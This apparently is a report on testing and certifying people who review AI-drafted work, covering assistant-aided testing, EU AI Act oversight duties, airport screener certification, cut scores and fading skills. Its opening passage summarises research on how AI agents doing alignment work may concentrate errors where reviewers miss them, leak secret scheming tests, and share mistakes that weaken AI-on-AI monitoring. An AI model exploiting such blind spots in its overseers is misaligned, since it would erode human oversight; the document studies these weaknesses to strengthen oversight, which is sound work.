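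*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the current version of the argument. It concerns AI agents that research whether other AI systems are safe. Much of this research requires judgments that experts disagree about or get systematically wrong, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Training the agents on human approval would then concentrate their errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

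The paper adds that AI systems may make mistakes no human colleague would. For example, an agent might give a secret test for scheming the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model under test. Reviewers used to human errors may not think to check for this. AI systems with similar training may also make the same mistakes, so a second AI can be a weaker check than it seems. Shi and colleagues' data fit this concern, since Sonnet's and Gemini's results correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and either model.

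The paper offers an argument rather than experimental results, and it acknowledges that many current errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch. Even so, the natural errors in a test should come from the current version of the AI, after its training, because a catch rate from an older version may be too high.

### Testing the person with the assistant

If reviewers will use an AI assistant at work, testing them without one measures their performance at a different job. But if the assistant catches most of the errors, testing them with it can hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose the assistant correctly warns of 90% of errors, and two reviewers each act on 98% of those warnings. One finds 10% of the errors that the assistant misses, and the other finds 50%. Their overall catch rates are 89% and 93%. On a test with 20 flawed items, they would differ by less than one error on average,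 even though one finds five times as many of the errors that the assistant misses.

The test therefore has to include many items on which the assistant is wrong, and the tester has to score them separately. For the brief that gives $40 million as second-quarter revenue, and its correct version with $21 million, there are four cases:

| The brief gives | The assistant's advice | What the item measures |
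|---|---|---|
| $40 million | "This figure covers six months." | Whether the reviewer uses a good warning |
| $40 million | "This figure matches the filing." | Whether the reviewer catches an error the assistant missed |
| $21 million | "This figure should be $40 million." | Whether the reviewer rejects a false warning |
| $21 million | "This figure matches the filing." | Whether the reviewer accepts sound work |

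Most tests would contain too few items of the second kind by chance. A tester can find more by running the assistant on outputs that experts have already labelled, such as those in *FindTheFlaws*, and keeping the errors it misses. If the assistant misses 10% of errors, the tester would need 200 flawed outputs to find about 20 such errors. Experts should recheck the labels of those 20. The tester should also save the assistant's advice and show everyone the same text, because it may give different advice each time.

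The tester can find out whether the assistant helps or harms by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without it on the same items. If people catch 37% of these errors alone and 21% with the assistant, as in Shi and colleagues' comparison for Sonnet, about 125 independent judgments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes 25 reviewers per group with five such items each, or somewhat more because one person's judgments are related. The tester should also compare the results with a baseline of accepting every answer, which neither method in *Confirmation bias* beat.

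Where today's experts disagree, a tester can sometimes use answers found later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training data ends. Reviewers would judge the AI's attempt without knowing the outcome, and the tester would score their judgments against the published result. Reviewers who follow the field may already know that result, so these problems don't stay usable for long.

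Neither approach provides ground truth for work that no expert can judge and no later result has settled. A tester can only look for a trend, for instance by giving the same items and assistance to beginners, trainees and near-experts. If all three groups catch about half of the errors the assistant misses, the method may still work when the AI is further ahead of its reviewers. If near-experts catch 60%, trainees 40% and beginners 15%, there is little reason to expect the method to work then.

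## Certifying human overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires competent overseers for some AI systems, but it does not require anyone to show that these people catch errors. It therefore gives employers and regulators no standard for certifying that they do.

### What the rules require

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that develop or professionally use AI take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Already applies |
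| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems design them so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Organisations that use high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Nothing binding, since it is guidance | Final draft in August 2026 |

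The EU weakened Article 4 of the AI Act in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that they no longer have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

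The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, confirms in *AI literacy* that organisations don't need certificates to comply. It recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part. A firm could keep complete records without knowing whether anyone on its staff would notice an AI error, such as a six-month total in a quarterly brief.

Article 14 addresses error catching more directly. It requires developers to enable overseers to monitor the system, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies", and to override or stop it. But developers only have to make detection possible, and nobody has to check that a particular overseer detects anything. Article 26(2) doesn't define "competence". Results from a work-sample test would presumably be better evidence of competence than an attendance list, but the article doesn't require such results.

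The July amendments postponed the application of both provisions without changing their wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports the postponement for high-risk duties in general. Neither provision would cover most reviewers of financial briefs, because a system that drafts investment briefs is probably not high-risk under the Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that compliance tests could range from simple checklists to much more expensive methods, and that "effective" oversight is hard to define.

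Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. ISO/IEC (2025) describes 42105 as guidance on human control and monitoring of AI for all types of organisation. A European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), available from Germany's standards institute, DIN, has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI system's output uncritically. Another clause covers the competency of people who review remote biometric identifications, such as face matches from street cameras. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the wording may change. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. A developer might test for automation bias by trying a design on a group of users rather than testing each overseer.

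Existing certificates in AI governance mostly test knowledge. The International Association of Privacy Professionals uses a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as AI law and risk management for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, also uses a multiple-choice exam for its certificate in AI auditing. These exams may suit people who write policies or plan audits, but a candidate could pass without ever having compared an AI draft with its source.

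### How airports certify X-ray screeners

Airport security is a better model, because screeners have to find rare, dangerous objects among thousands of harmless ones. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, X-ray operators must pass a standardised image test before they start work and recertify at least every three years. Recertification includes another image test and an evaluation of their performance on the job. Between certifications, they also have to practise recognising threats.

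Koller and Schwaninger described one such test in 2006, in which screeners judge 256 images of bags, half of which contain a prohibited object. The scores are highly reliable, partly because each image takes only seconds, so screeners can judge all 256 in one sitting. Reviewing 256 financial briefs at ten minutes each would take about 43 hours. However, a test with so many threats probably overstates the share of threats that screeners find at work. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2013 that newly trained US screeners missed more threats when threats were rare.

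Threat image projection measures screeners' performance during ordinary shifts. The X-ray machine's software adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they notice it. Whether or not they do, they then see a message that the weapon was fictional. No real weapon is involved, so nobody has to retrieve one that a screener missed. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that an individual's results become reliable only after a lot of data has accumulated, which can take months. The projected images can also look artificial, and screeners may start to recognise ones they have seen before.

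The evidence for regular practice is fairly good. In a 2008 study by Koller and colleagues, screeners who trained on a computer became better at finding prohibited objects, including some that weren't in the training set. This supports frequent practice more than it supports a three-year interval between certifications.

Certified screeners don't guarantee a secure checkpoint, though. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, an officer patted down an investigator and missed a fake explosive taped to his back, a failure that no image test could have predicted.

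### The claim and its scope

A certifying body that copied the airport model would first have to decide what to claim. "Certified AI overseer" is too broad, because nobody can test a person on every AI system and every kind of work. For the reviewers of financial briefs, an honest certificate might read:

*During one week in March 2027, the holder reviewed 160 briefs on listed US companies, which version 3 of the firm's drafting system had written from Forms 10-Q. Half of the briefs contained an error. The holder had ten minutes per brief, the filing and a calculator, but no AI assistant. The holder fully corrected 68 of the 80 flawed briefs and wrongly changed 7 of the 80 correct ones.*

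These results are compatible with a true catch rate of 76% to 91% and a false alarm rate of 4% to 17%, by the Wilson formula. The certificate should include both ranges and a note that the rates come from an announced test, since people may catch fewer errors on an ordinary day.

The details in the claim determine where an employer can rely on it:

| Part of the scope | What this certificate covers | What would need another test |
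|---|---|---|
| Domain | Quarterly filings of listed US companies | Insurance accounts or legal contracts |
| AI system | Version 3 of the drafting system | A version that makes different errors |
| Tools | The filing and a calculator | An AI assistant, because people may stop making corrections they would have made alone |
| Error types | Wrong periods, wrong companies, miscalculations and missing warnings | Poor judgment about a company's prospects |

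A certificate this narrow is less useful to a job seeker than a general title. A certifying body could make it more portable by testing people on several AI systems and reporting a separate result for each. If a reviewer catches 85% of one system's errors and 60% of another's, an average of 72.5% would mislead employers that use only one of the systems.

### One total score or separate hurdles

The 160 briefs test error catching directly, but a certifying body may also want to test whether candidates understand AI systems and make good decisions about escalating problems. It then has to decide whether a strong result on one test can make up for a weak result on another.

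Suppose a candidate scores 95 on a knowledge test, 90 on a situational judgment test and 50 on the work sample. The average is 78, so if the cut score is 75, the candidate passes despite missing many errors. If candidates must pass each test separately, this candidate fails because of the work sample.

Verí proposes separate hurdles for a workplace test with four layers:

1. A knowledge test, such as AICOS-S or GLAT.
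2. A questionnaire on how people verify AI output, with a short verification task where performance matters.
3. A questionnaire on how people relied on AI during a realistic problem.
4. A practical challenge based on the job, such as supervising an AI agent within set permissions and recovering when a plan fails.

Verí suggests that a person should meet thresholds for knowledge and verification, and show in the practical challenge that they can control an agent's actions, recover from mistakes and confirm that the work is finished. A high knowledge score would not make up for giving an agent permission to change files when the task only required reading them. Nobody has evaluated the full set of tests or its thresholds, which Verí presents as a design for researchers to validate.

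The layers are useful for deciding what training someone needs, but the questionnaires are less suitable for a certificate because candidates can fake their answers. The practical challenge is closest to a work sample, so an issuer who wants to claim that certificate holders catch errors should give it the most testing time. The test of AI knowledge might not need a passing score, since a good reviewer could fail it because of unfamiliar jargon.

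Each extra requirement also rejects some good candidates. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of meeting each of four requirements, and the results are independent, the chance of meeting all four is only 81%. The work sample alone needs two requirements, a minimum share of errors caught and a maximum rate of false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

Verí also suggests that serious breaches of safety or integrity could result in automatic failure. This makes sense for deliberate conduct, such as claiming to have checked a page the reviewer never opened, but it would be too harsh for missed errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of serious errors has a 35% chance of catching all of them on a test that contains ten, so a rule that fails anyone who misses one would reject this reviewer about two times in three.

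### Setting the cut score

The Angoff method is a common way to set a cut score. Experts imagine a reviewer who is just good enough for the job and estimate the chance that this person would catch each error. The cut score is the sum of these estimates. If they add up to 15.8 for 20 flawed briefs, the cut score would be 16. The experts should see the pilot results before they finalize their estimates.

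Another way to set the passing score is to test two groups of reviewers, one whose work audits have shown to be good and one whose work they have shown to be poor, and choose the score that best separates them. This ties the passing score to real work, but few firms are likely to have enough audit data on individual reviewers. A firm should not choose a score just because it lets a convenient share of its staff pass.

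Wherever the pass mark is, some people will end up on the wrong side of it by chance. Suppose the job requires a true catch rate of 80%, so a candidate has to catch 16 of 20 errors to pass. If all the errors are equally difficult, the binomial formula gives each reviewer's chance of passing. The last column applies the same 80% standard to a test with 80 errors.

| True catch rate | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 64 of 80 |
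|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 75% | 41% | 18% |
| 80% | 63% | 57% |
| 85% | 83% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% |

Nearly a quarter of the people who catch only 70% of errors pass the shorter test, but almost none pass the longer one. Neither test separates people well if their true catch rates are close to 80%, but mistakes about those people matter less.

The share of certificates that go to people below the standard depends on who applies. If 40 candidates truly catch 70% of errors and 60 catch 90%, about 67 people pass the shorter test, and 14% of them are below the standard. About 61 pass the longer test, and only 2% of them are below the standard.

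Retakes make the short test much easier to pass. Someone who catches 70% of errors has a 56% chance of passing at least one of three versions, compared with 9% on the longer test. An issuer who allows retakes could combine the results of all attempts, unless the candidate has had more training in between.

Raising the passing score to 18 of 20 would reduce wrong passes without making the test longer. Only 4% of the 70% reviewers would pass, but 32% of the 90% reviewers would fail. An employer might accept that failure rate for a job in which a missed error could kill someone, but a firm that struggles to find reviewers probably would not.

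The longer test takes about 27 hours, because it needs 80 correct briefs as well as the 80 flawed ones. A two-stage test would save many candidates time. Everyone starts with 20 flawed and 20 correct briefs. Those who catch at least 18 errors meet the catch requirement, and those who catch 12 or fewer fail. The rest continue through all 80 flawed briefs and must catch 64 errors in total. About two thirds of reviewers who catch 90% of errors would finish after the first stage, and at most 7% of those who catch 70% would pass. The false alarm requirement could work the same way, although some people who had already met the catch requirement would then have to continue.

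### Certifying a miss rate below 5%

In some jobs, missing 20% of errors is unacceptable, and an employer may want proof that a reviewer misses fewer than 5%. The reviewer would have to catch about 60 planted errors without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, according to the formula Lijo uses for perfect scores.

Very good reviewers will often fail this test. Someone who misses only 2% of errors, well within the standard, has a 30% chance of catching all 60. Even someone who misses 1% has only a 55% chance. The issuer could allow one miss, but the test would then need 93 errors to support the same claim.

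The result also applies only to the mix of errors on the test. If 55 of the 60 errors were wrong figures and only five were missing warnings, catching all 60 would show little about how well a reviewer catches missing warnings. Separate claims about figures and warnings would require about 60 errors of each type. For most jobs, reporting the observed catch rate and its uncertainty range would be more honest than promising a miss rate below 5%.

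### New models and fading skills

A certificate can become outdated because the AI system changes or because the reviewer does. A new version of the drafting system may stop confusing reporting periods and start leaving out warnings. A reviewer certified on version 3 is as skilled as before, but the firm no longer knows how many of the system's errors that reviewer catches.

Retesting everyone after every update would be impractical. A firm with 30 certified reviewers could instead ask each to check ten flawed briefs from the new version, mixed with correct ones. That gives 300 results on flawed briefs, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if some errors are harder to catch than others, as they usually are. If the rate is close to the old one, certificates could remain valid until their normal renewal date.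 If it has fallen sharply, everyone needs training and a new test. Knowledge tests need updating too.

Overseers' skills can also fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of a task, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. A reviewer who no longer writes briefs may forget where companies hide bad news in a filing.

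The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

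The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the drop. It also measured how well doctors found adenomas themselves, not how well they caught the AI's errors, though a reviewer needs that unaided skill to catch what an AI assistant misses. If the AI did cause the drop, a doctor's skill can decline within months, and a three-year certificate would last far too long.

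People who learn a job with AI, including new reviewers, may never acquire the skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average.

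Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in live work and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. They argue that such measures keep working even when the overseer's judgment has declined. Their case for general decline is weaker, because much of their evidence consists of self-reports or concerns other tasks, such as writing essays. They answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a person can evaluate a search result at leisure, while an agent's user has to follow and approve a series of actions.

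Given this uncertainty, annual renewal seems more sensible than a certificate for life. The renewal test could be shorter than the first test if the firm has collected results from planted errors during the year. People who normally work with an AI assistant should do part of the test without it, so that the issuer can see whether their own skill is declining. A long absence from the job should also trigger a retest.

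### Certifying the person or the whole arrangement

A reviewer's results depend partly on things the employer controls, such as workload, software and whether a colleague rechecks the work. So a certifying body could assess a firm's whole review process instead of the individual reviewer, by auditing the briefs the firm sends out and estimating how many still contain errors.

Individuals should be tested because people differ widely in how many errors they catch, and a firm can't assign work or training sensibly without knowing who misses which errors. Article 26(2) also requires the overseers themselves to be competent. An audit of the whole arrangement may miss a weak reviewer if a strong colleague catches the errors that reviewer overlooks, and its result becomes less useful if the strong colleague leaves.

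But a personal certificate may reassure an employer too much. A manager who learns that the reviewers are certified might cut their time per brief from ten minutes to five. In the search model Lijo uses, this could reduce the share of errors found from 86% to 63%, even though every certificate would still be genuine. The employer might also use the certificates to blame a reviewer for an error that almost anyone would have missed at that speed.

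An employer also cannot work out how well reviewers will perform together from their individual results. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But suppose each catches 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, and half of the errors are hard. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 85%, because they tend to miss the same hard errors. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act normally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately. A certifying body would have to test the pair to find out how much the second person adds.

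How the issuer resolves this also matters to candidates, because someone who fails could lose a job. On the short test with a cut of 16, about one in 25 reviewers who catch 90% of errors would fail by bad luck. Average scores on past work-sample tests have also differed widely between racial groups. An issuer should therefore check that the test doesn't reward irrelevant advantages, such as familiarity with a particular document viewer. Candidates with disabilities should be able to use the tools they use at work.

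Candidates need a way to appeal, because experts sometimes label a correct output as wrong. Showing candidates the disputed items would make leaks more likely, so an independent expert could review the items for them. Mitchell and colleagues describe monitoring people with planted errors in live work as a form of workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance.

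On balance, an employer should use tests of individual reviewers to decide whom to train and which work to assign, and audits of the whole arrangement to decide whether its output is safe to release. If a certifying body certifies only individuals, it could at least make each certificate valid only under the time, tools and workload used in the test. A reviewer certified at ten minutes per brief would then have grounds to object when a manager allows only five.
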